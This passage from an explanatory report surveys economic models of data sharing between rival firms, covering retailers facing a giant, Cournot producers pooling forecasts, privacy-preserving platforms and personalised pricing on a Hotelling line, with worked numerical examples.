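If both retailers offer the popular good, each earns f_1/3 and their joint profit is 2f_1/3. If one offers the runner-up instead, it earns f_2/2, the other earns f_1/2, and their joint profit is (f_1 + f_2)/2. The retailer with the runner-up gains by switching to the popular good if f_1 is more than 1.5 times f_2. But splitting gives the higher joint profit until f_1 is 3 times f_2, so between these ratios both retailers offer the popular good even though this lowers their joint profit.

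Suppose 50% of customers in a segment want one good and 25% want another. The two retailers would earn a combined 0.375 per customer if they offered different goods, against 0.333 if both offered the popular one. But the retailer with the less popular good would earn 0.125, and could earn 0.167 by switching to the popular one.

The same comparison without the giant gives different thresholds:

| f_1 divided by f_2 | No giant: retailers choose | No giant: best for the pair | With giant: retailers choose | With giant: best for the pair |
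|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | split | split | split | split |
| 1.5 to 2 | split | split | same good | split |
| 2 to 3 | same good | split | same good | split |
| Above 3 | same good | split | same good | same good |

The giant thus creates a conflict between 1.5 and 2, and removes one above 3.

Finding the best acceptable mediator in this setting would take a much larger linear program. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz instead compare simple mediators with a demanding benchmark, the joint profit a mediator could reach if the retailers had to join and obey. If the ratio is at most 1.5 in every segment and the outside options are not too high, a mediator can reach this benchmark (Theorem 6). It draws lots to decide which retailer offers the popular good, with odds that give the stronger retailer its outside option.

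If the ratio is above 1.5 everywhere, they use a variant of the general mediator. This variant always recommends the popular good to the stronger retailer, and recommends it to the other as often as the stronger retailer's outside option allows. The resulting joint profit is at least three quarters of the benchmark, again for outside options within certain limits (Theorem 7). Theorem 8 extends this result to markets with both kinds of segment by using each mediator in the segments it suits.

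The figure of three quarters is too high for part of this range. The mediator secures at least f_1/2 in each segment, whatever the outside options. Where f_1/f_2 is above 3, the benchmark is 2f_1/3, so three quarters is correct. Where f_1/f_2 is between 1.5 and 3, the benchmark is (f_1 + f_2)/2. Here the proof treats f_2 as at most a third of f_1, but it is at least a third and can approach two thirds, so the argument guarantees only three fifths of the benchmark.

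An example shows that the lower figure matters. Suppose Retailer 2 can distinguish 100 equally common segments and Retailer 1 can't distinguish any. In each segment 55% of customers want one good, 35% want another, and no good sells in more than one segment. Let the outside options be 0.274 for Retailer 2 and 0 for Retailer 1, which Theorem 7 permits. If both retailers obeyed the mediator, one could sell the popular good in each segment and the other the runner-up, for a joint profit of 0.45. But neither will offer a runner-up by choice. Even with the popular goods to itself, Retailer 2 could earn at most 0.275, only 0.001 more than its outside option, so it will accept very little competition from Retailer 1. No mediator that both retailers would accept can raise joint profit above 0.276, about 61% of the 0.45 benchmark.

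Two of the paper's examples show these obstacles separately. In one, a fully informed retailer refuses any scheme that helps its rival, and this alone limits joint profit to about three quarters of the benchmark. In the other, the ratio is just above 1.5 and both retailers insist on the popular good, which limits joint profit to about four fifths. Side payments help with the first obstacle because they can compensate the informed retailer, but they don't help with the second because the temptation to copy remains after the payment.

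### When the giant's presence ends sharing

It seems natural that small firms would share more when they face a stronger outsider. Theorem 9 confirms this for retailers whose joint data identify every customer. If sharing can raise their joint profit without the giant, it can also do so with the giant. Suppose no scheme helps against the giant. Then doing nothing is optimal, and by Theorem 5 one retailer must already be right about every customer. Every customer therefore already gets a right offer even when the giant is absent, so sharing cannot raise joint profit without the giant either.

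The result fails when some customers stay indistinguishable. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz describe a market with three equally common segments, to which this example adds numbers. Everyone in segment X wants g1, and everyone in segment Y wants g3. In segment Z, 50% want g1, 30% want g2 and 20% want g3. Retailer 1 recognises X but confuses Y with Z, while Retailer 2 recognises Y but confuses X with Z.

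When a customer from Z arrives, Retailer 1 offers g3 because it thinks the customer may well be from Y. Retailer 2 offers g1 because it thinks the customer may be from X. At least one of the two offers is right for 70% of segment Z, purely because the retailers make different mistakes.

Pooling lets both retailers recognise Z. Without the giant, one then offers g1 and the other g2, and together they reach 80% of the segment. The retailer offering g2 earns 0.30 and would earn only 0.25 by switching to g1, so it keeps g2. With the giant, a retailer would earn 0.15 from g2 and 0.167 from a three-way split of g1. Both retailers therefore offer g1, and the giant gets the half of the segment that g1 doesn't reach.

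| | Joint profit without sharing | Joint profit with full pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Without the giant | 0.900 | 0.933 |
| With the giant | 0.561 | 0.556 |

A selective scheme doesn't help the retailers. They could improve on no sharing only if one offered g1 in segment Z and the other offered g2, but neither will offer g2 when the giant is present. They therefore do best to share nothing. The loss from pooling is small, though, and the example proves only that such markets are possible.

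A giant can also make pooling profitable. In the earlier example, full pooling lowered joint profit from 1 to 0.90, but once a giant joins the market, it raises joint profit from 0.583 to 0.600. Retailer 1 learns nothing from the exchange and its profit falls from 0.367 to 0.300, so it would need a side payment of at least 0.067 to agree. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz remove the need for this payment by adding a mirror-image set of customers about whom Retailer 2 knows more, so that each retailer's gain on one set makes up for its loss on the other.

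### Giving data to the giant itself

The giant in these examples has no use for the retailers' data, and nothing they do changes its offers. *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets* (Bhargava, Dubus and colleagues, 2025) studies a giant that can learn from a small rival and can also choose how hard to compete with it. It finds that the small rival may want to share its data with the giant, even for free.

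Their giant is a generalist, firm 1, with a monopoly in market A. It might be a search company. It enters market B, perhaps smartwatches, where a specialist, firm 2, already sells. The generalist's product in each market improves with data from the other. The prices that buyers will pay are

P_A = A + v_A + θ(q_1 + Φq_2) − 2q_A

P_1 = B + v_1 + θq_A − 2(q_1 + q_2)

P_2 = B + v_2 − 2(q_1 + q_2).

A and B are the products' basic quality levels, which are equal in the model. The q's are quantities sold, and q_A is the generalist's sales in market A. Each v is an improvement in quality that a firm buys at a cost of v²/2. The number θ measures how much a unit of data from one market adds to the product in the other. Φ is 1 if the specialist shares its data and 0 if it doesn't. The specialist first decides whether to share its data, then both firms invest in quality, and then both choose quantities.

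If investments were fixed, the specialist would not share its data. Sharing would improve the generalist's product in market A, so the generalist would sell more there, collect more data, and use it to improve its product in market B.

The result reverses because the generalist does adjust its investments. Once it receives data from every watch the specialist sells, it loses something whenever the specialist's sales fall. Investing in its own watch takes sales from the specialist and so cuts off part of the data that supports its main business. It therefore invests less in B and sells less there, and the specialist expands. Solving the model with A = B = 1 and θ = 0.2 gives these figures:

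| | Specialist keeps its data | Specialist shares its data |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist's investment in B | 0.464 | 0.438 |
| Generalist's sales in B | 0.347 | 0.338 |
| Specialist's investment | 0.154 | 0.162 |
| Specialist's sales | 0.115 | 0.122 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.0146 | 0.0165 |
| Generalist's profit, both markets | 0.296 | 0.303 |
| Consumers' gain in A | 0.147 | 0.152 |
| Consumers' gain in B | 0.213 | 0.211 |

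The specialist's profit rises by about 12%, so it would pay a little to have its data accepted. Since both firms gain, a payment could go in either direction, depending on who bargains better. The specialist's profit rises with the fraction of data it shares, so it shares everything. If the generalist had stayed out of market B, the specialist would have been indifferent to sharing and could have asked for a fee. The generalist can therefore get the data on better terms by entering the market.

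Consumers in market B always lose, because total sales there fall. Consumers in market A gain if θ is below about 0.31 and lose if it is higher. In the example, consumers in A gain more than consumers in B lose. With a stronger link between the markets, both groups lose while both firms profit, which is why Bhargava and colleagues warn against blanket support for data sharing between businesses.

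The argument holds only if the specialist commits to sharing before the generalist invests, since sharing afterwards only strengthens a rival whose plans are already fixed. It also requires a product that investment can still improve, because in a mature market the generalist has little investment to hold back. In the main model, the generalist can use the specialist's data only in market A. If it can also use the data to improve its own watch, the specialist still shares for free only when the data are valuable enough across markets.

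The model covers a single round of competition, so it omits the risk that the generalist uses the data over several years to drive the specialist out. In ESMT Berlin's *Specialist firms can benefit from sharing data with big tech competitors* (2025), David Ronayne, one of the paper's four authors, advises firms to consider such longer-run effects, including mergers. The paper's main illustration is the watchmaker Mobvoi, whose customers must let Google see their data even though Google also sells watches. Mobvoi also gets to use Google's servers, so its choice is weak evidence for this motive.

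In *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (2025), Taitler, Madmon and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way. A publisher competes for readers with an AI platform that can buy material from outside experts. In their example, winning all the readers is worth 1 to either side, and buying a complete set of expert data costs the platform 0.32. If the publisher shares nothing, the platform buys the whole set and takes every reader, so the publisher earns 0 and the platform 0.68.

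The publisher does better by handing over 68% of its data and paying the platform 0.1 per unit to take it. The platform can then answer 68% of requests without expert data. Expert data would be new to it only 32% of the time, so the platform would gain no more from buying it than the data costs, and it buys none. The publisher keeps 32% of readers and earns 0.252 after paying the platform 0.068, while the platform earns 0.748.

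In this version of the model, the platform never gains from a deal in which it pays the publisher, because it could win every reader by buying expert data instead. Taitler and colleagues find that both sides can gain from such a deal when the publisher's data and the experts' data overlap less, because each source then adds something the other lacks.

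## Producers who each hold a forecast of demand

The theory of information sharing between rivals began in the early 1980s with a simpler market than the retailers'. A few producers make the same good, and each decides how much to make using only a rough forecast of demand. Economists call this *Cournot competition*, in which firms choose quantities and the price adjusts until everything sells. The producers are all estimating the same number, unlike the retailers, who each knew a different fact about a customer.

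In the standard version, which Liu and Rahimian use, n producers with no production costs sell at the price

P = a + θ − Q.

Q is total output, a is the usual strength of demand, and θ is this season's departure from it. θ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance u. Each firm i sees a *signal* s_i, which is θ plus an independent, normally distributed error with variance τ. The firms decide whether to pool their signals before seeing them, and those that join report truthfully.

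### How a forecast turns into profit

Firm i earns q_i(a + θ − Q), so given what it knows, its best quantity is

q_i = ½(a + its forecast of θ − its forecast of the others' output).

Quantities are therefore strategic substitutes. A firm that expects its rivals to make one more unit makes half a unit less.

At this quantity the firm expects a price of q_i, so its expected profit is q_i². Averaged over all seasons, this is a²/(n + 1)² plus the variance of q_i. The first term is the same whatever the firms know, so the figures below omit it, along with the similar constants in consumers' gain. A firm therefore prefers whichever arrangement makes its own output vary more. Kirby (1988) proved this in a slightly more general model in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*. A firm profits from varying its output with demand, but it profits less when every rival does the same.

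Without sharing, firm i's best forecast of θ is m_i = ρs_i, where ρ = u/(u + τ). If its forecast is m_i, it expects a rival's forecast to be ρm_i on average, which is closer to zero. Suppose each firm produces a/(n + 1) + βm_i. Substituting this into the formula for the best quantity gives β = ½(1 − (n − 1)βρ), or

β = 1/(2 + (n − 1)ρ).

With full pooling, all the firms have the same forecast m, and each knows exactly what the others will make. Each produces (a + m)/(n + 1). The pooled forecast m has variance u − 1/(1/u + n/τ), which is higher than the variance of m_i because a better forecast follows θ more closely. But each firm responds to it less, since 1/(n + 1) is smaller than β. Whether pooling raises profits depends on which change is larger.

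### Why two identical producers refuse

With two firms, u = 1 and τ = 1, ρ is 0.5 and β is 0.4 when the firms don't share. Each forecast has variance 0.5, so each firm earns 0.4² × 0.5 = 0.080. When they pool, the forecast has variance 2/3 and each firm's response to it is 1/3, so each earns 0.074. Consumers gain half the variance of total output, and pooling raises that variance from 0.240 to 0.296.

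| | Each firm's profit | Joint profit | Consumers' gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.080 | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.280 |
| Full pooling | 0.074 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.296 |

Both firms refuse. No side payment between them can help, because joint profit falls, as it did in the price-cutting market at the start.

A firm with an optimistic private forecast can produce more, expecting its rival to be less optimistic. After pooling, both firms produce more in the same seasons and push the price down just when demand is strong. Kirby splits the effect of pooling into three parts. A firm gains from its own better forecast, loses because its rivals' forecasts also improve, and loses again because the firms' forecasts no longer differ. In the example, the first part adds 0.017 to a firm's profit, and the other two together subtract 0.023.

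Instead of exchanging signals, a firm could publish its own. In the example, publishing alone lowers a firm's profit from 0.080 to 0.056 and raises its rival's to 0.097. If the rival has already published, the firm earns 0.097 by concealing its signal and 0.074 by publishing it, so concealing is more profitable in both cases. Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, established this for two quantity-setting firms whose goods are substitutes. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, allowed any number of firms and let each choose how much of its signal to reveal. In the only equilibrium, firms revealed nothing, however closely their signals were correlated.

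Clarke (1983), in *Collusion and the Incentives for Information Sharing*, concluded that firms in this market never all want to share information unless they can also coordinate their output afterwards, so a data exchange looks like a sign of collusion. Clarke called this unfortunate, because society does best when firms share what they know and still compete. But several details of the market can reverse Clarke's conclusion.

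### Prices, costs and differentiated goods

The table below repeats the two-firm calculation for other markets. In the demand rows, θ and the signal errors again have variance 1. In the cost rows, each firm knows its own unit cost exactly, and the two costs are independent with variance 1. Where goods are differentiated, a rival's quantity or price has half the effect of the firm's own. Profits can be compared only within a row.

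| What is uncertain, and what firms choose | Neither discloses | Only this firm discloses | Only its rival discloses | Both disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common demand, quantities, identical goods | 0.080 | 0.056 | 0.097 | 0.074 |
| Common demand, quantities, differentiated goods | 0.099 | 0.080 | 0.122 | 0.107 |
| Common demand, prices, differentiated goods | 0.163 | 0.222 | 0.264 | 0.296 |
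| Own costs, quantities, identical goods | 0.250 | 0.444 | 0.361 | 0.556 |
| Own costs, prices, differentiated goods | 0.250 | 0.218 | 0.268 | 0.236 |

If firms set prices and are unsure of common demand, each does best to disclose its information whatever its rival does, as Vives also showed. A rival that learns that demand is strong raises its price, and some of its customers switch to the firm that told it. Consumers are worse off because prices now rise most when they most want to buy. In the table's example, consumers lose 0.292 and the firms gain 0.266, so total surplus falls slightly. Vives found that sharing between price-setters can still be best for society if the goods are close substitutes. In this example, a rival's price would need to affect a firm's sales about 0.7 times as much as the firm's own price does, instead of half as much.

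Uncertainty about a firm's own costs also favours disclosure when firms choose quantities. A rival that learns of a firm's low costs cuts its own output, which leaves more of the market to the firm just when each sale earns it the most. The rival expands when it learns that the firm's costs are high, but the firm then has fewer sales to lose. Shapiro (1986), in *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly*, found that exchanging cost data raises profits and welfare because more of the output comes from the cheaper producers. Consumers lose because total output varies less, and they gain more from a rise in output than they lose from an equal fall. In the table's example, total surplus rises from 0.750 to 1.222 while consumers' gain drops from 0.250 to 0.111. Shapiro also showed that only an association of the whole industry is stable, meaning that no group of firms could do better by leaving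 to form its own.

The result reverses again when firms compete on price and their costs are uncertain. Gal-Or (1986) proved in *Information Transmission* that each firm's dominant strategy is then to conceal its cost information. A rival that learns a firm's costs are high expects it to charge a high price and raises its own, so the firm gains customers when it earns the least on each. Jeitschko, Liu and Wang (2018) describe the motive as keeping the two firms' prices from moving together. This is an exception to the rule that a firm gains, on average, when rivals learn about its own costs or demand. Currarini and Feri derive that rule from a profit formula that does not cover price-setters with uncertain costs.

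Raith (1996) brought nearly all these models into one framework. Whether firms are uncertain about demand or costs matters less than what a rival learns from a signal. Suppose all the producers buy the same raw material and each has a rough forecast of its price. Their uncertainty is about costs, but each firm's forecast helps the others predict their own profits, so they refuse to share, just as they do with forecasts of common demand. If each firm instead knows its own situation exactly, rivals can learn from a signal only about the firm that sends it, and quantity-setting firms want to share.

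### Exchanging forecasts instead of publishing them

The second row of the table is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm would earn 0.107 if both disclosed and 0.099 if both concealed, yet each earns more by concealing, whether or not the other discloses. A binding exchange with reciprocal access solves this because the firms can then only both disclose or both conceal, so both sign.

Firms gain from pooling their forecasts when their goods are differentiated enough, because a rival's response to the shared forecast then does less damage. Currarini and Feri (2007), in *Bilateral Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, restate Raith's limits for common demand. Let μ be the effect of a rival's quantity on a firm's price, divided by the effect of the firm's own quantity. With n firms, full pooling raises every firm's profit if μ is below 2/(n + 1) and lowers it if μ is above 2/(√n + 1). Between these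 limits, the effect on profit depends on how accurate the signals are. For two firms the limits are 0.67 and 0.83, and with the variances used here pooling raises profit for μ up to 0.73.

Steeply rising costs have the same effect as differentiated goods. Kirby gives each firm a production cost of dq², so that both overproducing and chasing a wrong forecast become expensive. With identical goods and the price formula above, full pooling raises every firm's profit if

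d ≥ ½(√(n[1 + (n − 1)ρ]) − 1).

For the two firms in the example, this is about 0.37. With d = 1, pooling raises each firm's profit from 0.049 to 0.053. Kirby checked that the gain survives when new firms can enter freely. In one numerical case, the market supports 5.92 firms if they pool and 5.88 if they don't. So, at least where costs rise steeply, trade associations that collect and circulate sales figures are not proof of collusion, contrary to what Clarke's model suggests. Kirby did not test whether industries with such associations have steeply rising costs. Currarini and Feri report that there is still little empirical work on information sharing, partly because sharing is often illegal and so hard to observe.

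### A pool that its members would rather not have

Reciprocal access cannot hold two identical producers in a pool, since each one's outside option is still 0.080, but it can hold three.

In this example, the signals are more accurate, with τ = 0.25 and u = 1 as before. The goods are again identical and cost nothing to make.

| Firms in the pool | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
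| None | – | 0.0617 |
| Two | 0.0611 | 0.0570 |
| Three | 0.0577 | – |

If all three firms pool their forecasts, a firm that leaves would reduce its profit from 0.0577 to 0.0570, so none leaves. Yet each would earn 0.0617 if the pool did not exist. The pool raises consumer surplus from 0.241 to 0.260. This increase exceeds the firms' combined loss, so total surplus rises from 0.426 to 0.433. Kirby proved that consumers gain from pooling in this model whatever the number of firms, and suggested that this may be why government agencies often publish industry statistics that producers will not compile themselves.

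Such a pool is hard to start. A firm that joins an empty pool learns nothing new, so having no pool is also an equilibrium. The pool also cannot grow one firm at a time, because the second firm's profit would fall from 0.0617 to 0.0611 if it joined. Only the third firm has a reason to join, and by then it loses either way, but less by joining.

The pool is fragile for a second reason. A firm that leaves expects 0.0570 because it assumes that the other two will keep sharing. But those two would earn 0.0611 each by continuing and 0.0617 by stopping. If they reconsidered, they would dissolve the pool, and the firm that left would also earn 0.0617. Malueg and Tsutsui studied agreements among three firms that have to withstand departures by groups as well as by single firms. They found no sharing when goods are identical, according to Currarini and Feri. Full pooling in the example therefore requires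 that members can't leave together, or that they have committed to keep sharing with whoever remains. Kirby assumes that the decision to join is binding.

Liu and Rahimian work out when full pooling withstands the departure of a single firm. The condition depends on the ratio r = τ/u, the noise in the signals relative to the uncertainty about demand. For three firms it is

16 − 2r − 60r² − 18r³ ≥ 0,

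which holds up to r = 0.47. The limit is 0.87 for four firms, 1.07 for five and 1.39 for ten, and it approaches 1.62 as the number grows without end. In a larger market, a firm that leaves gives up access to more signals. When signals are very noisy, on the other hand, the rivals' output hardly responds to demand even after they pool, so a firm with a forecast of its own can exploit it almost alone.

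Rules that limit results to firms that contributed information are less common than the theory might suggest. Kirby surveyed 64 trade associations, of which 24 ran an information exchange. Only eight of the 24 had such a rule, and some associations sold the results to anyone who would pay.

### Private exchanges between some of the firms

Firms can exchange signals in pairs instead of pooling them across the whole industry. Currarini and Feri call a set of such exchanges *pairwise stable* if no firm wants to end one of its exchanges and no two firms both want to start a new one.

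With three identical producers, no pair wants to start. With four, a pair may. The table keeps τ at 0.25.

| Firms that share with one another | Each of them earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0413 |
| Two | 0.0415 | 0.0387 |
| Three | 0.0397 | 0.0362 |
| Four | 0.0376 | – |

Two firms that swap signals learn more about demand, and therefore about what the two outsiders are likely to produce, without telling the outsiders anything. The benefit of what they learn about the outsiders grows with the number of outsiders, and with four firms it just outweighs the harm the partners do to each other by acting on the same forecast. Currarini and Feri put the turning point for four firms at a correlation of 0.75 between any two signals, and the correlation here is 0.80.

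The first pair's gain doesn't last, because the other two firms can then raise their own profits from 0.0387 to 0.0389 by forming a pair too. All four firms end up with 0.0389, less than the 0.0413 they started with, even though no association or outside pressure made them share.

In Currarini and Feri's four-firm example, three firms that share information with each other refuse to exchange it with the fourth when the correlation is above 0.71. Joining would raise the fourth firm's profit from 0.0362 to 0.0376, but would lower each of the other three's from 0.0397 to 0.0376. The three already know enough to guess the fourth firm's signal fairly well, so admitting it would mostly inform a rival.

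They also prove that exchanges between every pair of firms are always pairwise stable if there are at least three firms. As they point out in their 2007 paper, pairwise stability is a weak test because it lets a firm end only one exchange at a time. A firm that can end all its exchanges at once may leave. With four identical producers, such a firm stays only if the correlation is above 0.53, which corresponds to the limit of 0.87 on r in the larger pool.

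Some firms may also know more than others. In one of the survey's examples, five firms have independent signals. The firm with the most informative signal exchanges signals with all four rivals, while each rival exchanges with only one other rival. A signal is worth less when many firms already use it, so the central firm's signal is worth having only because it is so informative.

### A platform that masks reports and adds its own forecast

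An online marketplace could run the pool as a mediator. In Liu and Rahimian's model, the platform collects the members' reports, adds random noise with variance m to each, and gives the members a single estimate of θ. The noise protects each member because its rivals learn less from its report. This is a form of *differential privacy*, a standard way to limit what published results reveal about any one contributor.

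With two identical producers, adding noise to the reports is never enough to make sharing worthwhile. In the first example, where u and τ are both 1, each firm earned 0.080 alone and 0.074 in the pool. Noise with variance 0.1 lowers each firm's profit in the pool to 0.073, and noise with variance 1 raises it to 0.076. As the noise grows, this profit approaches 0.080 but never reaches it, because the noise obscures the rival's report as well as the firm's own.

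The platform can attract members if it has something of its own to offer. Suppose it also has a forecast of demand, with error variance τ_p, and includes it in the estimate that only members receive. Two firms will then share even without added noise if τ_p is below about 5.2, so the platform's forecast can be five times as noisy as theirs. With τ_p = 5, the choice looks like this:

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
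|---|---|---|
| Neither joins | 0.0800 | 0.0800 |
| Only Firm 1 joins | 0.0883 | 0.0761 |
| Both join | 0.0764 | 0.0764 |

The first firm to join gets the platform's forecast and reveals nothing to a rival who stays out. The second then joins to limit its losses. Both firms end up below 0.080, though total surplus rises from 0.280 to 0.306. Unlike the three producers' pool, this one is easy to start because each firm does better by joining, whatever the other does.

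A platform with a worse forecast can still get firms to join by adding noise. With τ_p = 10 and no noise, a firm whose rival has joined would earn 0.0753 by joining and 0.0780 by staying out. It joins only if the platform adds noise with a variance of about 6.7 or more. At m = 7, it earns 0.0791 by joining and 0.0790 by staying out. Liu and Rahimian prove that enough noise always gets every firm to join, however many there are, as long as the platform has some forecast of its own.

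This result is weaker than it sounds, because so much noise leaves little of the firms' information in the pool. At m = 7, a report carries one eighth of the information in the signal behind it. The proof lets the noise grow until the estimate is nearly the platform's own forecast. At that point, firms join to get access to the platform's data, and they give up almost nothing in return.

The right amount of noise also differs between firms. A firm with an accurate signal needs more protection because it gives away more information, while a poorly informed firm may join without any noise on its report. In one of the paper's examples, τ_p is 20 and Firm 2's signal has error variance 5. If Firm 1's signal has error variance 1, Firm 2 will join without any noise on its own report, provided the platform does not add too much noise to Firm 1's.

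Liu and Rahimian conclude that a platform seeking to maximise total surplus should add only enough noise to make every firm join, because surplus under full participation always falls as noise rises. They also conclude that in some markets the noise required leaves total surplus lower than if no firm had shared. This would happen when the platform's forecast is too poor to attract the firms without a lot of noise.

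Their surplus formula doesn't support that conclusion, however, because it assumes that members rely only on the platform's estimate. This assumption is harmless without noise, since the estimate then contains everything a firm knows. With noise, a firm will also use its own clean signal, as the paper's analysis of who joins correctly assumes. For τ_p = 10 and m = 7, the formula gives a total surplus of 0.115, compared with 0.280 without sharing. When firms also use their own signals, sharing raises total surplus slightly, to 0.283.

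More noise can raise it further. If the platform gave both firms its own forecast and asked for no reports, total surplus would be 0.286 and each firm would earn 0.081, more than it earns with no sharing or in the noisy pool. In this example, a platform that can't get the firms to share without adding a lot of noise would do better to publish its own forecast and not collect theirs.

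## Sellers who set a separate price for each customer

The producers in the last section all sold at one market price. Under *personalised pricing*, a seller sets a separate price for each customer, as in the invented price-cutting market at the start of this report.

Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, list retail, travel, personal finance, mobile gaming and dating among the industries with documented personalized pricing. Sellers often present the personal price as a discount sent by email or through an app, to avoid a backlash. Hong (2026), in *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of ‘personalized pricing’*, reported that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in August 2026 to warn companies that they could break the law by failing to disclose their use of personal data in pricing.

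### Two shops at the ends of a line

The standard model goes back to the economist Harold Hotelling in 1929. Customers are spread evenly along a line of length 1, with shop A at 0 and shop B at 1. A customer at point θ pays a travel cost of tθ to reach A and t(1 − θ) to reach B. Distance can also stand for taste, so a customer "near" A may prefer A's brand. Everyone values the good at v and buys one unit from the shop where price plus travel cost is lower. The good costs nothing to make, and v is above 2t, which is high enough that everyone buys.

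In *Pareto-Improving Data-Sharing*, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz begin with the case in which B knows every customer's location and A knows none. A posts a single price p, and B sees it before making each customer a personal offer.

B can cut its offer to zero if it has to, so A keeps a customer only if p + tθ is below t(1 − θ), which means θ < 1/2 − p/(2t). A's profit is therefore

p(1/2 − p/(2t)),

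which is highest at p = t/2. A sells to the nearest quarter of customers and earns t/8. B charges each of the others just enough to match A's offer, which is t(2θ − 1/2). This price rises from 0 for the customer at 1/4 to 3t/2 for the customer at B's door. It averages 3t/4 over three quarters of the customers, so B earns 9t/16.

### Why no price for the whole data set suits both shops

If B gives A all its data, both shops can make personal offers. For each customer, the more distant shop cuts its price to zero and still loses the sale. The nearer shop charges the difference in travel costs, which is t(1 − 2θ) on A's half of the line and t(2θ − 1) on B's half. Each shop earns t/4.

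The figures below use t = 64 and v = 160 for four customers, one from the middle of each quarter of the line. Prices change at a steady rate within each quarter, so the average over these four equals the average over everyone.

| Customer's location | No sharing | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | buys from A at 32 | buys from A at 48 |
| 3/8 | buys from B at 16 | buys from A at 16 |
| 5/8 | buys from B at 48 | buys from B at 16 |
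| 7/8 | buys from B at 80 | buys from B at 48 |

Per customer on the line, A's profit rises from 8 to 16 and B's falls from 36 to 16, so A would pay at most 8 for B's data and B would want at least 20. Joint profit falls by 12, or 3t/16.

Consumers gain 16, or t/4, and total surplus rises by 4, or t/16. The increase in total surplus comes entirely from the second quarter of customers, who used to travel to B for a personal discount and now buy from A, which is nearer. The quarter nearest A loses from full sharing, because these customers used to pay A's posted price, which A had to keep low enough to attract others who lived further away.

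The shops' combined profit would be highest if neither had any data. Each would then post a price of 64 and earn 32, and consumers would gain 80. Data raises a shop's profit whatever its rival knows, from 32 to 36 if the rival has none and from 8 to 16 if the rival has it all. But when both shops have all the data, each earns 16 instead of the 32 it would earn if neither had any.

### Sharing that raises both profits

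Seller A's posted price limits what its competitor B can charge, because any customer A can't identify could buy from A at that price instead. B therefore gains if A raises its posted price, and B can get A to do so by choosing which customers to reveal to A.

Suppose B tells A about every customer between 1/8 and 1/2. A makes these customers personal offers, so its posted price now matters only for the eighth of customers nearest to A. Customers on B's half also see the posted price, but B always undercuts it. A no longer needs a price low enough to attract customers as far away as 1/4, so it raises the posted price from 32 to 48, the most it can charge without losing any of the nearest eighth.

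B gives up its sales to customers between 1/4 and 1/2, which earned it 4 in profit, but it can charge everyone on its own half 16 more, which adds 8. Its profit rises from 36 to 40 without any payment, A's rises from 8 to 15, and consumers lose 7.

In general, if B reveals customers from ε to 1/2, with ε no more than 1/4, A earns t(1/4 − ε²) and B earns t(3/4 − ε). As ε approaches 0, A's profit approaches 16 and B's approaches 48. Sharing part of B's data thus undoes the competition that the data created, moving combined profit back toward what two shops earn without any data and consumers' gain back toward 80.

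Consumers as a whole gain only if ε is above about 0.207, and B gains only if ε is below 3/16, or 0.1875. So every scheme in this family that B would join without a side payment harms consumers as a whole. When ε is between about 0.207 and 1/4, joint profit and consumers' total gain both rise, but B loses and needs a side payment to join.

### A sale that harms no customer

Gradwohl and Tennenholtz also look for schemes that leave every customer at least as well off as before. The best of these for the two shops reveals only the customers from 1/4 up to 3/8. A's posted price stays at 32, because A would have to lower it below 16 to win a few more customers, which isn't worthwhile.

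The revealed customers switch from B to A, which is closer. B loses t(2θ − 1/2) on each of them and A gains t(1 − 2θ). The scheme stops at θ = 3/8 because beyond that point B would lose more than A gains. In total, A gains 3t/64 and B loses t/64, so their joint profit rises by t/32. A must compensate B, and any payment between t/64 and 3t/64 leaves both firms at least as well off as before. The customers who switch gain t/64 in total, and no other customer's price changes.

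Revealing everyone from 1/4 to 1/2 is better for consumers. A gains 4 and B loses 4, so a payment of exactly 4 leaves both shops where they started, and consumers gain 4. No scheme can do more for consumers without lowering joint profit, since every customer already buys from the nearer shop and the shops have nothing left to give up. (The paper prints consumers' gain here as v − 15t/6, which would be a large loss. Its own formula gives v − 15t/16.)

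| Customers B reveals to A | A's posted price | A's profit | B's profit | Joint profit | Consumers' gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 8 | 36 | 44 | 96 | 140 |
| All | – | 16 | 16 | 32 | 112 | 144 |
| 1/8 to 1/2 | 48 | 15 | 40 | 55 | 89 | 144 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 32 | 12 | 32 | 44 | 100 | 144 |
| 1/4 to 3/8 | 32 | 11 | 35 | 46 | 97 | 143 |

These profits exclude side payments.

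When only one shop has data, B needs a payment to profit from any sharing scheme that harms no customer. The customers nearest A lose if A's posted price rises above 32, so such a scheme has to keep that price at 32 or below. But then B can't charge anyone more than it did before, and it can't earn more from its own sales.

### Trading customers instead of paying

If both shops have data, they can trade it with each other. Suppose each shop knows a different half of the customers, and both groups are spread along the whole line. Each shop makes personal offers to the customers it knows and posts a price for the rest. Without sharing, each earns 22, the average of 8 and 36.

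B now reveals its customers between 1/4 and 3/8, and A reveals its customers between 5/8 and 3/4. Each shop loses 0.5 on the customers it reveals and gains 1.5 on those it learns about, so each earns 23. No money changes hands, and no customer is worse off. The two groups needn't be the same size. If customers are evenly spread within each group, the exchange works as long as neither shop has more than three times as many exclusive customers as the other.

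More realistically, some customers are known to both shops and some to neither. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz take four equal groups: those known only to A, only to B, to both, and to neither. A's posted price now has two jobs. It competes with B's personal offers for the customers only B knows, and with B's posted price for the customers nobody knows. Writing p_A and p_B for the posted prices, A chooses p_A to maximise

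p_A[(1/2 − p_A/(2t)) + (1/2 − (p_A − p_B)/(2t))].

B solves the mirror image of this problem, and both post 2t/3. Adding up the four groups gives each shop a profit of 25t/72.

Full sharing has an advantage here that it lacked before. Once both shops know three of the four groups, their posted prices apply only to the fourth. They stop using those prices to poach each other's known customers and raise them from 2t/3 to t. This isn't enough to make up for the fiercer competition over everyone else, and each shop's profit falls to 5t/16. With t at 64 and v at 160, the results are:

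| Four equal groups | Each shop's profit | Consumers' gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
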